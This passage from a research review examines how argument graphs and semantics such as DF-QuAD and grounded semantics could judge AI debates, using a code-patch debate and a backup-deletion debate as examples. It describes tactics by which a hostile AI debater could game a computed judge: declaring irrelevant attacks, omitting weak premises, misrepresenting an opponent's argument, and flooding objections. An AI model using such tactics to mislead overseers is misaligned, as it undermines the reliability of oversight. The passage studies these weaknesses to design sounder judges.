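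The collections also define "argument" differently. One labels sentences according to five expressions, including "so", "if" and "I agree that". The best model scored 0.96 on that collection, but models trained on it never scored above 0.63 on any other.

These models are older and smaller than those used for most of the 2026 results, and detecting an argument is a different task from labelling an attack. But Cunningham and colleagues found a similar failure in labelling relations. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight other collections of attacks and supports, was right on only 21% of the parliamentary pairs, worse than choosing among the three labels at random. Claude Haiku 4.5, with no special training, reached 68%. Large general models appear to be safer for unfamiliar debates, though they can be sensitive to the prompt. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 64% to 45% when the researchers added examples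 to its prompt.

### Reconstructing whole debates

Most of these tests present arguments in pairs or in short texts. Sanayei and colleagues used whole debates, namely *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 shorter debates from DebatePedia, a website of arguments for and against proposals. They removed the attack and support arrows from each debate's graph and gave four language models a numbered list of the arguments in their original order. The models ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest, and the researchers compared each ranking with one computed from the original graph.

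The reference rankings come from QuAD, the method that DF-QuAD was designed to improve on. For an argument with both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the strength calculated from the attackers alone and the strength calculated from the supporters alone. This produces sudden jumps in strength. For example, an argument of base strength 0.5 with one supporter of strength 0.5 has a final strength of 0.75. Adding an attacker of strength 0 lowers this to 0.625 under QuAD but leaves it at 0.75 under DF-QuAD.

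The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain request, the four models averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. Few-shot chain-of-thought, in which the prompt contains three solved examples with the reasoning written out, did best on average, raising the correlation to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on *Twelve Angry Men*. The correlation was lower for longer debates, at 0.33 for the act with 39 arguments and 0.28 for the act with 33, compared with 0.43 for the act with 11.

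The order of the arguments also mattered. When the researchers rearranged them without changing the graph and retested one of the models, Llama 3 70B, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. The model had evidently been using the flow of the conversation to infer which arguments responded to which. That may work in an orderly exchange, but less well if a debater returns to an old point.

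A model can have a low correlation with QuAD even if it read the debate correctly. The prompt asked for a ranking based on logical strength as well as on attacks and supports, but QuAD gave every argument the same starting score of 0.5. Ranking a sound argument above a poor one could therefore lower a model's correlation.

The researchers' other test avoids this problem. They asked the models to list the arrows, and counted an arrow as correct only if both ends and the label were right. With three solved examples, 54% of the arrows that the models listed for *Twelve Angry Men* were correct (precision), and they found 61% of the real ones (recall). In the longest act, precision fell to 41%. On DebatePedia, both figures were about 71%. No argument in these graphs pointed to more than one other, which makes them simpler than a debate where one reply can answer several objections.

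The four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024 and have since been replaced. Size helped, since Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models. Training for step-by-step reasoning did not help in the one model tested, DeepSeek R1, which did about as well as the best of the four on *Twelve Angry Men* and worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required output format. Current models would probably recover more of the arrows, but GPT-5.4's 43% on the Swiss brochures suggests that finding the exact target is still difficult.

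### How one wrong arrow changes the winner

The effect of a wrong arrow depends on where it is in the graph. In the patch debate, Con objects that empty input still crashes the program (a1), and Pro replies that the parser rejects such input earlier (a2). If the software finds a2 but misses its arrow to a1, the result under DF-QuAD is the same as if it had missed a2 altogether, because a1 keeps its full strength of 0.8:

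g = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.7) = 0.16 − 0.3 = −0.14

final strength of C = 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.14) = 0.43

C falls from 0.718 to 0.43, and Con wins, although the software read all five arguments correctly and found the other three arrows. Other mistakes have different effects:

| Error in the graph | Strength of a1 | Strength of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.718 | Pro |
| Arrow from a2 to a1 missing | 0.8 | 0.43 | Con |
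| a2 supports a1 instead of attacking it | 0.98 | 0.358 | Con |
| a2 supports C instead of attacking a1 | 0.8 | 0.565 | Pro |
| s1 attacks C instead of supporting it | 0.08 | 0.11 | Con |
| Arrow from a1 to C missing | 0.08 | 0.75 | Pro |

In the fourth row, the software correctly identifies that a2 helps Pro but not which objection it answers. Pro still wins, by a smaller margin. Identifying the side correctly can therefore be enough to produce the same winner, though a slightly stronger objection would have changed the result.

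None of these errors changes the verdict under grounded semantics, where Con wins because Pro never answers a3, the point about the test suite. That verdict depends on the arrow from a3 to C, which makes little difference under DF-QuAD. An accuracy score for argument mining weights all arrows equally, so the score alone is not enough to predict how often verdicts will be wrong.

As a rough estimate, suppose the software finds each of the four arrows with the same probability r, independently of the others, and adds no false ones. C exceeds 0.5 under DF-QuAD only if the software finds the arrow from s1 and either finds the arrow from a2 or misses a1's attack. The probability that Pro wins is therefore r × (1 − r × (1 − r)). With a recall of 0.61, the average on *Twelve Angry Men*, Pro would win only 46% of the time. With a recall of 0.9, Pro would win 82% of the time, so almost one verdict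 in five would still be wrong.

Such errors don't necessarily average out in large debates, because the losses may fall mostly on one side. Cunningham and colleagues compared graphs of full parliamentary debates with graphs of summaries written by language models. One provision, which called for a regulatory reform programme to continue, had a strength of 0.47 in the full debate, slightly on the losing side. In the graph of Claude Haiku's summary it had 0.89, because the summary had reduced all the opposition to a single attack. Summarising a long debate to make the graph easier to extract would therefore risk losing much of one side's case.

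### Ways to reduce the errors

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) describes checks in ordinary software that reliably find missing fields, arrows that lead nowhere and arguments that support one another in a circle. A language model can find these faults too, but when Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed 112 correct graphs, it wrongly reported faults in 11, and it sometimes gave a different verdict when given the same graph again. Neither result bears on the patch debate's main risk, because a graph in which a2 supports a1 is well formed.

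Bąba and Chudziak also suggest flagging any graph in which the main claim is defeated or undecided. This makes sense for an essay, whose author presumably argued for the main claim, but in a debate it would flag every verdict for Con as suspect.

Another option is to ask a model more than once and take a vote. Pietroń and colleagues put each question to a model in four different wordings and used its stated confidence to break ties. On average, this raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me. GPT-5.2 gained less, rising from 78.0% to 80.4% on UKP and from 91.9% to 92.4% on Args.me. Voting helps only with errors that depend on the wording. The researchers also found that different models shared some weaknesses, such as missing implicit criticism, so adding more models may not help much.

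Baba and Chudziak had models debate the label of a pair of arguments before another model decided it. When they did this only for the 14% of pairs where the model that first labelled them was least confident, the debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. When they did it for every pair, the debates corrected 249 and made 236 wrong, because a plausible case for the wrong label often overturned a correct answer.

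Weights on the arrows limit the damage from uncertain labels. Suppose the software can't determine whether a2 attacks a1 and gives the arrow a weight of 0.5. The attack then counts as 0.45, a1 keeps a strength of 0.44, and C ends at 0.574, so Pro still wins. The winner changes only if the weight falls below about 0.24. This works as long as the weight reflects how likely the arrow is to be real, but Pietroń and colleagues found that models' estimates of their own certainty were only partly reliable. A low weight can also mean that an attack is real but weak, and the semantics doesn't distinguish this from an uncertain attack.

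The most direct remedy is for debaters to label their own arguments as attacks or support. The experts in ARGORA say whether they agree, and in the Qnt-Arg method of Han and colleagues, each model says whether its argument supports or attacks the disputed answer. AI debaters could do the same in every turn and give the number of the statement they are addressing.

But a declared arrow shows only that a debater claimed to attack something. Suppose Con replies to Pro's point about the parser (a2) with "The code is poorly documented" and declares this an attack. The remark may well be true, and a model asked only about its truth might give it a strength of 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, a2 would fall from 0.9 to 0.09, a1 would recover to 0.728, and C would end at 0.459. Con would win with a remark that has no bearing on whether the parser rejects empty input. To prevent this, someone has to check whether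 each declared attack is a real one. That again means choosing between "attack" and "neither", but only for the pairs the debaters have named.

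## Unstated premises in debate arguments

In the patch debate, Con rejects Pro's claim that the patch fixes the crash because nobody ran the test suite (a3). Con never explains why untested code should count as broken, so the objection is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, because speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in. A program that builds an argument graph has to fill in the same gaps, and how it fills them can determine who wins.

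### What debaters leave out

Some missing premises are harmless. *Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments* (Hunter, 2007) gives the example of a husband who tells his wife she needs an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. He doesn't add that a forecast of rain is a reason to take an umbrella, because they both know it. Con's missing premise is different because Pro might well reject it, so leaving it out hides the point on which the two sides disagree.

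Speakers can also omit the conclusion. *A Relevance-Theoretic Framework for Constructing and Deconstructing Enthymemes* (Black and Hunter, 2009) discusses an example in which someone who is offered coffee replies, "Coffee will keep me awake." This means yes if the speaker wants to stay awake and no if the speaker wants to sleep. The same sentence could therefore support or attack the claim that the speaker wants coffee.

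An unstated premise can determine whether an argument supports a claim, counts against it, or has no bearing on it. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) illustrates this with a torn spider's web and the claim that a large insect recently escaped. The tear supports the claim if the added premise is that webs tear when trapped prey escapes. It counts against the claim if the premise is that a small insect fled, and is irrelevant if the premise is that wind tears webs.

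Annotators might disagree about whether Con's objection about the tests attacks the root claim, C, because there are at least two fair ways to complete it:

- "A patch counts as a fix only after it has passed the tests." The objection then attacks C.
- "Passing the tests would have made us more confident in the patch." The objection then doesn't attack C.

The choice decides the winner under grounded semantics, but not under DF-QuAD as long as the objection keeps its base strength of 0.2. But if both sides work under a strict testing policy, 0.2 is too low, and at 0.7 Con would win under DF-QuAD too. The missing premise can therefore affect an argument's strength as well as its links to other arguments.

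### Completing an argument from common knowledge

Hunter defines a complete argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a set of premises and α is a claim. The premises must be consistent and entail the claim, and none may be superfluous. An approximate argument is any set of premises paired with a claim, whether or not it meets these conditions. An enthymeme is an approximate argument that contains only some of the intended argument's premises, too few to prove either the claim or its opposite.

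In this model, each agent scores every statement from 0 to 1 by how far it considers the statement common knowledge between the two agents. The speaker leaves out premises that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the husband gives the forecast 0.5 and the umbrella rule 1, he mentions only the forecast. The listener then looks for statements that would complete the argument, preferring those it considers most widely shared.

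If both agents have the same scores, and every score is 0 or 1, the completions that the listener finds always include the intended argument, though they may include others. If their scores differ, the listener may miss it. For instance, the wife might reason that the forecast means it will rain, and that she will need an umbrella if it does. Her version reaches the right conclusion but commits her husband to the prediction that it will rain, when he may only have thought that the forecast was reason enough. In a debate, an opponent could attack that prediction.

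Hunter measures this kind of distortion by counting the possible situations that fit each version. The husband's premises leave open whether it will rain, so they fit two situations, while his wife's fit only one of them. Her version therefore has an "efficiency" of 1/2 relative to his. A value below 1 means the listener has added something that doesn't follow from the intended argument.

Hunter also proves that leaving out premises doesn't change the verdict on a tree of arguments if the tree keeps its shape. This is reassuring only when the speaker specifies which arguments attack which. That information can also help the listener recover missing premises, because a reply should contradict something in the argument it attacks.

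That help becomes a risk when the speaker is hostile. If Con declares that the remark about poor documentation attacks Pro's point about the parser (a2), a program that accepts this declaration will look for a premise that makes the attack work, such as "Poorly documented parsers don't reject empty input," and so supply an argument that Con never made.

Black and Hunter extend the model to missing conclusions. Each agent has a public list of questions it wants answered, and the listener looks for the conclusion that answers the most pressing question with the least effort. This suits debates in one respect, because both sides know the question. However, the model covers conversations in which people exchange information or investigate something together. Black and Hunter also assume that the speaker wants the listener to recover the intended argument, but a debater may prefer to be misunderstood.

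### What an attack has to hit

Structured argumentation represents the premises and reasoning inside each argument and uses them to determine which arguments attack each other. Modgil and Prakken (2013) describe one such system in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. It has strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which only create a presumption. An attack must target an uncertain premise, a defeasible step, or the conclusion of such a step.

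In their example, someone believes that John was in Holland Park one morning because they saw him there. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks the conclusion. But Jan is John's friend and has a reason to lie, which undercuts his testimony as the sprinkler undercut the case for rain. One could also add to the original argument the implicit premise that the observer's senses were working normally, and treat Jan's testimony as an attack on that premise.

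Whether an attack on an unstated assumption succeeds can depend on whether the program treats the assumption as a premise or as part of a step. In the version of ASPIC+ that Prakken and de Winter (2018) present in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, an attack on a premise or conclusion fails if the attacker is weaker than its target, but an attack on a defeasible step succeeds regardless of their relative strength. Suppose Con has weak evidence that some input reaches the patched code without going through the parser. Con's attack may fail if the program treats "All input goes through the parser" as an unstated premise of a2, but it succeeds if the program treats that assumption as part of the step from a2's premise to its conclusion.

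An abstract graph of the kind Dung introduced contains none of this detail. Prakken and de Winter show the consequences with a short exchange about a hike:

- Tom says that there is time for a hike.
- Ben says that clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel.
- Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny.
- Dan says that the clouds aren't mist, but they won't grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead.

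If each remark attacks the one before, grounded semantics accepts Dan's and Ben's remarks and rejects the hike, even though Dan argued for going. Earlier researchers had avoided this result by adding an attack from Dan's remark to Ben's and supports for Tom's proposal, which made the hike acceptable. Prakken and de Winter instead wrote out the premises and steps of the arguments. The clouds then led to three competing forecasts (rain, sun, and dry but cloudy), none favoured over the others. Some preferred extensions supported the hike and others opposed it, so grounded semantics would leave the question undecided. Prakken and de Winter consider this a better result because the conflict over the weather was unresolved.

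Dan's remark caused the trouble because it contained both an objection to Tom's forecast and a separate reply to Ben. The reverse problem arises when several arguments share one unstated premise. If a2 and Pro's point about the bounds check (s1) both depend on the reviewed code being the code users will run, refuting that premise should weaken both. In an abstract graph, this happens only if someone notices the connection and draws an arrow to each argument.

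### Experiments on recovering missing premises

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) introduced an early test, ARCT, in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. Each question gives a reason, a claim and two candidate premises, and the task is to pick the premise that connects the reason to the claim. In one question, the reason is that readers' comments add a lot to an article, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The right premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract from work.

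Each wrong premise in ARCT is designed to lead to the opposite claim when combined with the reason. ARCT therefore tests whether a system can pick the premise that makes the reason support the claim rather than attack it. A simple language model did no better than chance on the test questions.

BERT, a language model from Google, reached 77% on the task at its best, only three percentage points below human performance. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) then trained BERT on the candidate premises alone, without the reasons or claims. BERT still reached 71%, even though it no longer had an argument to complete. Restoring the reason added four points and restoring the claim added two, which accounted for the difference. Niven and Kao concluded that cues in the wording could explain BERT's entire performance.

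Current models are far more capable than BERT, but the finding is still a warning about tests with prepared answers. In recent work, models write the missing premises themselves. In Feng and Hunter's *Making Implicit Premises Explicit*, DeepSeek v3.2 wrote the steps leading from a reason to a claim. Software then translated the sentences into logical formulas, treating phrases with similar meanings as equivalent, and checked whether the claim followed.

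The software confirmed that the claim followed in 27.6% of 250 ARCT arguments where it should have, using no added premise. This rose to 48.0% with one model-written step and 56.0% with three. Adding the correct premises supplied with ARCT instead raised the figure from 27.6% to only 29.2%. The software evidently failed to confirm many claims even when given premises that people find adequate, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a premise is bad.

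The same prompt also asked DeepSeek for an unhelpful chain of reasoning, which leads from the same reason to a neutral or opposite conclusion. A model that can argue in either direction is useful for generating test material, but a judge has to work out which chain the speaker meant.

Feng and Hunter (2026) tried a harder collection in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*. They took 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, divided equally between support, attack and no relation. They told DeepSeek the correct relation for each related pair and asked it to write premises that would make the connection explicit. The software then had to work out the relation from the result:

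| Added premises | Accuracy on three relations |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| One | 51.2% |
| Chain of four | 55.5% |
| Random choice | 33.3% |

With five steps, accuracy fell slightly, and the software recognised only about half of the attacks. These figures measure how well a model can justify a relation it already knows. In a debate, the two sides may dispute the relation itself, and nobody can give the model the answer in advance.

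Longer chains also attribute more unstated claims to the speaker. One author argued that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. A single added premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact, stays close to what the author wrote. The longer chain added the premises that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, and that the resulting air pollution harms human health. The author had made none of these claims, and an opponent could attack any of them.

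Logic alone can't prevent such additions, because adding "If the premise is true, so is the conclusion" makes almost any argument valid. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore uses logical entailment only to check that nothing is missing. Argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as relying on an expert's opinion, limit what an annotator may add, but someone still has to choose the right scheme.

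### Charitable readings and hostile debaters

A common rule for completing an argument is to be charitable. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, describe the most popular version as removing the argument's defect with the smallest possible change, and they reject this approach in principle. It also has a practical flaw in a debate, because it can reward a speaker for leaving out a weak premise.

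Pro's point that the parser rejects empty input answers Con's objection only if all empty input goes through the parser. Suppose some doesn't, because a bulk import tool skips the parser. If Pro states the premise, Con can attack it by pointing to the import tool. At a strength of 0.9, this attack lowers C to 0.459 under DF-QuAD, as the remark about documentation did, and Con wins.

Pro can do better by leaving the premise out, because the import tool then contradicts nothing Pro has said. A program may record Con's reply as unrelated, in which case Pro still wins. A program that fills in missing premises charitably might even supply a safer one, such as "Most input goes through the parser", which the import tool doesn't refute.

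Leaving a premise out can also make an argument more persuasive to people. *Enthymemes: The Starting of a New Life* (2006) describes Aristotle's enthymeme as an argument that the speaker and audience complete together. Listeners who supply a premise themselves may be slow to question it.

A less charitable rule instead lets Con misrepresent Pro's argument. Pro's argument concerns only empty input, but Con could reply, "Pro assumes that the parser catches every kind of bad input, and it doesn't." If the program adds this broader premise to a2 and accepts Con's attack at 0.9, Con wins by refuting something Pro never claimed. DF-QuAD gives the same result for this misrepresentation as for the real problem with the import tool. To tell them apart, the judge has to know whether Pro's argument needs the premise.

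### Asking debaters to state or disown a premise

The debaters could settle for themselves which unstated premises a speaker is committed to. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) distinguishes the commitments a speaker has expressed from "dark-side" commitments, which others can only infer. An opponent can test a suspected commitment by asking, "Are you committed to this or not?"

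This works well in both patch examples, because the question helps Con if Pro's argument needs the premise and helps Pro if Con invented it. If Con asks whether all empty input goes through the parser, Pro can say yes and face the objection about the import tool, or say no and explain how the parser then answers the point about empty input. Either answer exposes the weakness. If Con asks whether the parser catches every kind of bad input, Pro can say no, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

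Black and Hunter (2008) had already included such questions in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, where agents can query an enthymeme they don't understand. Those agents were investigating something together, whereas a debater has a reason to be evasive. Walton notes that in an earlier formal dialogue game, a player could answer "No commitment" to every question. He describes a rule against this, under which a dark-side commitment immediately becomes open if the player denies it, and the opponent may be able to use it as a premise.

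A formal game can keep a record of each player's hidden commitments, but nobody has such a record for an AI debater. Instead, a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate can be asked whether it accepts an unstated premise, without knowing how its answer will be used. If the copy and the current debater disagree, the opponent can point this out. But a debater that planned its evasion from the start could still give consistent answers. How much a refusal to answer should count against a debater is a question about the burden of proof.

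Questions can also be unfair because of what they assume. Walton's example is "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?", which is reasonable only if the person has already admitted to cheating. Con could similarly ask whether Pro still relies on the faulty parser. Pro needs to be able to reject the assumption without appearing to evade the question.

Questions also take up time, and Con can always ask for another premise. After Pro states that all empty input goes through the parser and that the parser rejects it, Con can still ask for the premise that rejected input can't cause a crash. Con might be asking seriously, since a badly written parser could crash while rejecting input, or might only be trying to use up Pro's turns. A limit on the number of questions would reduce the delay, but Con would then have to guess which unstated premise is false before running out of questions.

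## Burden of proof and unanswered arguments

Any limit on questions, words or turns leaves some arguments unanswered, and every argumentation semantics has a rule for how to treat them. The rule is easy to overlook because it follows from the definitions. It often determines who loses when neither side has proved its case, and therefore who bears the burden of proof.

### How a semantics treats silence

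Grounded semantics accepts every argument that nothing attacks, so a single unanswered attack defeats the root claim. Con's objection about the untested patch (a3) was weak, but it defeated the root claim because it went unanswered.

Under DF-QuAD, an argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps its base strength, so a weak objection that goes unanswered does little harm to a well-supported claim. If the claim has no support, however, even a weak objection can decide the outcome. A claim that starts at 0.5 and has one unanswered attacker of strength v ends at 0.5 × (1 − v), which is below 0.5 whenever v is above zero.

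Misra and colleagues state as an axiom that an argument without attackers is sufficient by default. In their scoring method, an argument with neither attackers nor defenders keeps its starting score of 1. With the paper's default settings, one unanswered attack of full weight halves the score to 0.5. If someone answers that attack with another of full weight, the score becomes (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07, which is higher than if nobody had objected. A debater therefore gains by refuting a bad objection and loses by ignoring it.

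### Dropped arguments in competitive debate

Student debaters call an argument "dropped" if the opposing team never answers it. *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* (Jacobs, 2020) describes the convention in American academic debate, where silence counts as consent. Even the weakest challenge needs a reply, if only to point out that it is implausible. Judges track the arguments and replies on a flowsheet and are not supposed to supply answers that the debaters missed. The *General Debate Judge Guide* tells judges to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it.

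Treating unanswered arguments as conceded is appealing for AI debate because a judge who knows little about the subject can still see that an argument received no reply. But the convention in human debate is milder than grounded semantics, under which an unanswered attack on the root claim settles the debate even if no one explains why it matters. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in Public Forum, a format for teams of two, generally grant a dropped argument, but the team that benefits must still explain its importance. In the World Schools and British Parliamentary formats, judges don't always grant it.

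Sometimes Con raises an objection, Pro ignores it, and Con never mentions it again. Jacobs calls this a double drop and reports that debate textbooks give judges no clear advice about it. A formal semantics automatically counts the objection in full, because the argument graph doesn't record whether anyone still relied on it at the end. This may not be a good way to resolve the matter.

### Why a debater might not answer

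Suppose an AI system wants to delete last month's backup of a company's files to free up disk space. Pro argues that this is safe, and Con argues that it isn't.

| Side | Argument | Base strength | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Deleting last month's backup is safe | 0.5 | Root claim |
| Pro | This week's backup contains the same files | 0.8 | Supports the root claim |
| Con | Nobody has tried restoring files from this week's backup | 0.4 | Attacks the root claim |

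Pro doesn't answer Con's objection. Grounded semantics rejects the root claim, while DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.7. Whether Pro's silence should count as a concession depends on the reason for it.

Pro may have no answer because nobody has tested the backup. In that case, it is correct to treat the objection as conceded, but that does not settle how much an untested backup matters.

Pro may instead have run out of words before it could cite a log of a successful restore. With a strength of 0.9, that log would have reduced the objection to 0.04 and raised the root claim to 0.88. The transcript and graph are the same as if no log existed, so no semantics can distinguish the two cases. An opponent can also cause this problem on purpose by raising more objections than anyone could answer within the word limit.

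An objection may also go unanswered because it was not worth answering. If Con had complained only that the backup folder has a confusing name, a sensible debater might have ignored the complaint and argued other points. Con would still win under grounded semantics. DF-QuAD gives a better result, provided that whoever sets the base strengths recognises the complaint as trivial. If the complaint has a strength of 0.05, the root claim ends with a strength of 0.875.

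Jacobs distinguishes two ways a debate can end. Debaters with enough skill, motivation and time would reach "genuine exhaustion", when nothing was left to say. Real debates often stop at "contingent exhaustion", because the time is up. Only genuine exhaustion makes silence good evidence that no answer exists. The original proposal for AI debate also sets a limit on the agents' statements, so an argument could go unanswered there because the debate had ended.

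Software could limit the effect of unanswered attacks by recomputing the verdict without each one. If removing an attack changes the winner, the debater who failed to answer it could get one short extra turn to answer that attack alone. In the backup debate, Pro would get the extra turn under grounded semantics. Under DF-QuAD with a threshold of 0.5, Pro would not get it, because removing the objection only raises the root claim's strength from 0.7 to 0.9 and Pro wins either way.

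A debater could also dismiss a trivial objection in a few words. But under grounded semantics, an unanswered "That's irrelevant" defeats an objection as thoroughly as a detailed refutation does, if the program records it as an attack.

### Production, persuasion and tactics

Lawyers have worked out finer rules for silence and doubt than either semantics contains. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, distinguish three burdens by asking who loses an issue, and when:

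- **Burden of production:** who loses if nobody provides any evidence on the issue?
- **Burden of persuasion:** who loses in the end if the evidence is balanced?
- **Tactical burden:** who would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now?

An earlier paper, Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), illustrates them with a murder trial. The prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent, and persuade the court of both. It doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence. If the accused claims self-defence, they must produce some evidence for it, such as a witness who saw the victim threaten the accused with a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. The tactical burden moves back and forth as each side adds evidence, while the other two are fixed by law.

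Civil law can divide the burdens differently. Someone who tries to escape a contract by claiming they were insane when they accepted it must produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court. If the evidence is balanced, the contract stands, whereas balanced evidence of self-defence in the murder trial would lead to an acquittal.

Grounded semantics places a burden of persuasion on whoever defends the root claim. Caminada shows this in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* by turning the semantics into a game. The proponent states that an argument has to be accepted. The opponent names an attacker and only has to maintain that it can't be ruled out. The proponent must then attack that attacker with an argument that has to be accepted, and so on. If the attacker has no attackers, the proponent has no move and loses. The grounded extension contains exactly those arguments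 for which the proponent has a winning strategy.

This kind of game can't represent the contract case, because the opponent can win on any issue just by raising enough doubt. Prakken and Sartor describe a modified game in which the roles can differ from one statement to the next. The defendant would be the opponent on whether there was an offer, but the proponent on insanity.

Neither grounded semantics nor DF-QuAD has a burden of production. A bare assertion enters the graph as an argument like any other, and grounded semantics accepts it if no argument attacks it. A program could add such a burden by leaving out of the graph any attack that cites no evidence.

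A computed judge makes the tactical burden easier to determine. Prakken and Sartor note that parties in a trial have to guess how the court will compare conflicting arguments. If AI debaters can see the graph and the strengths, they can compute after every turn who would lose if the debate ended there.

### Proof standards in the Carneades model

The burden of persuasion specifies who has to prove something, and a proof standard specifies how well they have to prove it. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) defines three standards. Each statement has arguments for it (pro) and against it (con), and an argument is "defensible" if all its premises hold. Stronger arguments may have priority over weaker ones.

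- **Scintilla of evidence:** the statement has at least one defensible pro argument.
- **Best argument:** some defensible pro argument has priority over every defensible con argument.
- **Dialectical validity:** the statement has at least one defensible pro argument and no defensible con argument.

In the backup debate, suppose both sides accept that this week's backup contains the same files and that nobody has tried restoring from it. Both arguments are then defensible. Suppose also that Pro's argument has priority, in line with its higher base strength. With the arguments and their relative strength unchanged, Pro wins under the best-argument standard because the root claim meets it, but Con wins under dialectical validity because Con's argument is still defensible.

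Under dialectical validity, as under grounded semantics, a single surviving objection can block a claim. The best-argument standard weighs the two sides, as DF-QuAD does, but it doesn't add arguments together, so ten objections can't defeat one argument that is stronger than each of them. The scintilla-of-evidence standard is too weak to pick a winner, since a statement and its opposite can both satisfy it, but it can serve as a burden of production.

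Gordon and colleagues apply their model to a murder trial. One witness says that the victim attacked the accused with a knife, and another says that the accused had time to run away. If neither testimony has priority, the claim of self-defence succeeds in a criminal case but fails in a civil one. Gordon and colleagues cite O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder and later lost a civil case over the same killing. They leave open how to model "beyond a reasonable doubt". One suggestion is to require the winning argument to be much stronger than its rivals.

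A gradual semantics can apply different standards of proof by using different thresholds. The root claim's 0.7 is enough to win at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. At 0.8, the claim loses because the restore log is missing; with the log, it would have reached 0.88. The root claim's base strength can also act as a presumption. If the claim that deletion is safe started at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same arguments would raise it only to 0.46.

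Carneades also has a more precise rule for silence, which depends on the type of premise:

| Type of premise | If nobody has questioned it | If the opponent questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Needs support | Needs support |
| Assumption | Holds | Needs support |
| Exception | Blocks the argument only if someone proves it | Blocks the argument only if someone proves it |

For an argument from expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues treat "The expert's claim is based on evidence" as an assumption, so an opponent only has to question it. They treat "The expert is unreliable" as an exception, so an opponent has to support it with evidence, because they consider it easier to find an instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there are none.

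The law isn't always clear about bare assertions either. Prakken and Sartor write that a Dutch civil court must accept an uncontested factual claim even without evidence. Gordon and colleagues, in a paper that shares an author with theirs, describe a claimant who must support the claim with evidence before the defendant's silence concedes it.

### When the root claim is undecided

A mutual attack like the one in the Nixon diamond can leave the root claim undecided under grounded semantics. A judge then has no reason to believe the claim or its opposite, but a zero-sum debate must still have a loser. In Caminada's game the proponent loses, because the proponent must keep the discussion from going in circles and the only available reply repeats an earlier argument.

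Competitive debate often uses the same rule, which debaters call presumption. If the first speaker fails to prove the resolution, the other side wins, even if its arguments are weak. According to an essay on Debate Central, the rule's main benefit is that it prevents ties, though the essay argues that this understanding of presumption is often too simple.

The outcome also depends on whether the rule applies only to the root claim or to every disputed point. Suppose Con now objects that the drive holding this week's backup has errors. One system log shows errors, another shows none, and neither is more credible. The arguments from the two logs attack each other, and the argument that the drive has errors also attacks the root claim. Grounded semantics accepts none of these arguments and leaves the root claim undecided, so Con wins if Pro bears the burden.

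Carneades applies a standard to each statement in turn. Under the best-argument standard, "The drive has errors" fails because the argument for it does not have priority over the argument against it. Con's objection uses that statement as a premise, so it is no longer defensible. Pro's supporting argument is then unopposed, so the root claim succeeds and Pro wins.

Critics of this approach argue that an unresolved or "zombie" argument should still be able to block others. Gordon and colleagues reply that choosing the best-argument standard puts the burden of proof on the side asserting the statement, and that side didn't meet it. In the backup debate the critics have the better case, since conflicting reports of disk errors are a good reason not to delete anything. Carneades can also produce this cautious result, but only if someone assigns the scintilla standard to "The drive has errors"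 and requires dialectical validity for the root claim.

Under DF-QuAD, a tie arises only when a claim's final score equals the threshold, for instance when the claim starts at 0.5 and its attackers and supporters balance. The winner then depends on whether the decision rule accepts a claim that scores exactly 0.5.

### Who should bear the burden in AI debate

In a dispute over whether an action is safe, there are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the side that says it is. A deleted backup may be impossible to recover, while keeping it longer only uses disk space. The system proposing an action may also know more about the plan than its opponent. Gordon and colleagues mention that civil procedure may give the burden to the party with better access to the evidence.

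But nobody can prove that an action has no possible hazards. If Con only had to raise a doubt, it could block almost anything by asking what happens if something goes wrong, and training would reward it for doing so. The rule for self-defence suggests a compromise. Con would have to produce some evidence of a specific hazard, such as the disk errors in the log. Pro would then have to persuade the judge that the hazard isn't real or doesn't matter.

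The burden of proof should also fall on the side arguing for the action, however the question is worded. If the root claim were "Deleting the backup is dangerous", an undecided result would count against that claim and so in favour of deletion.

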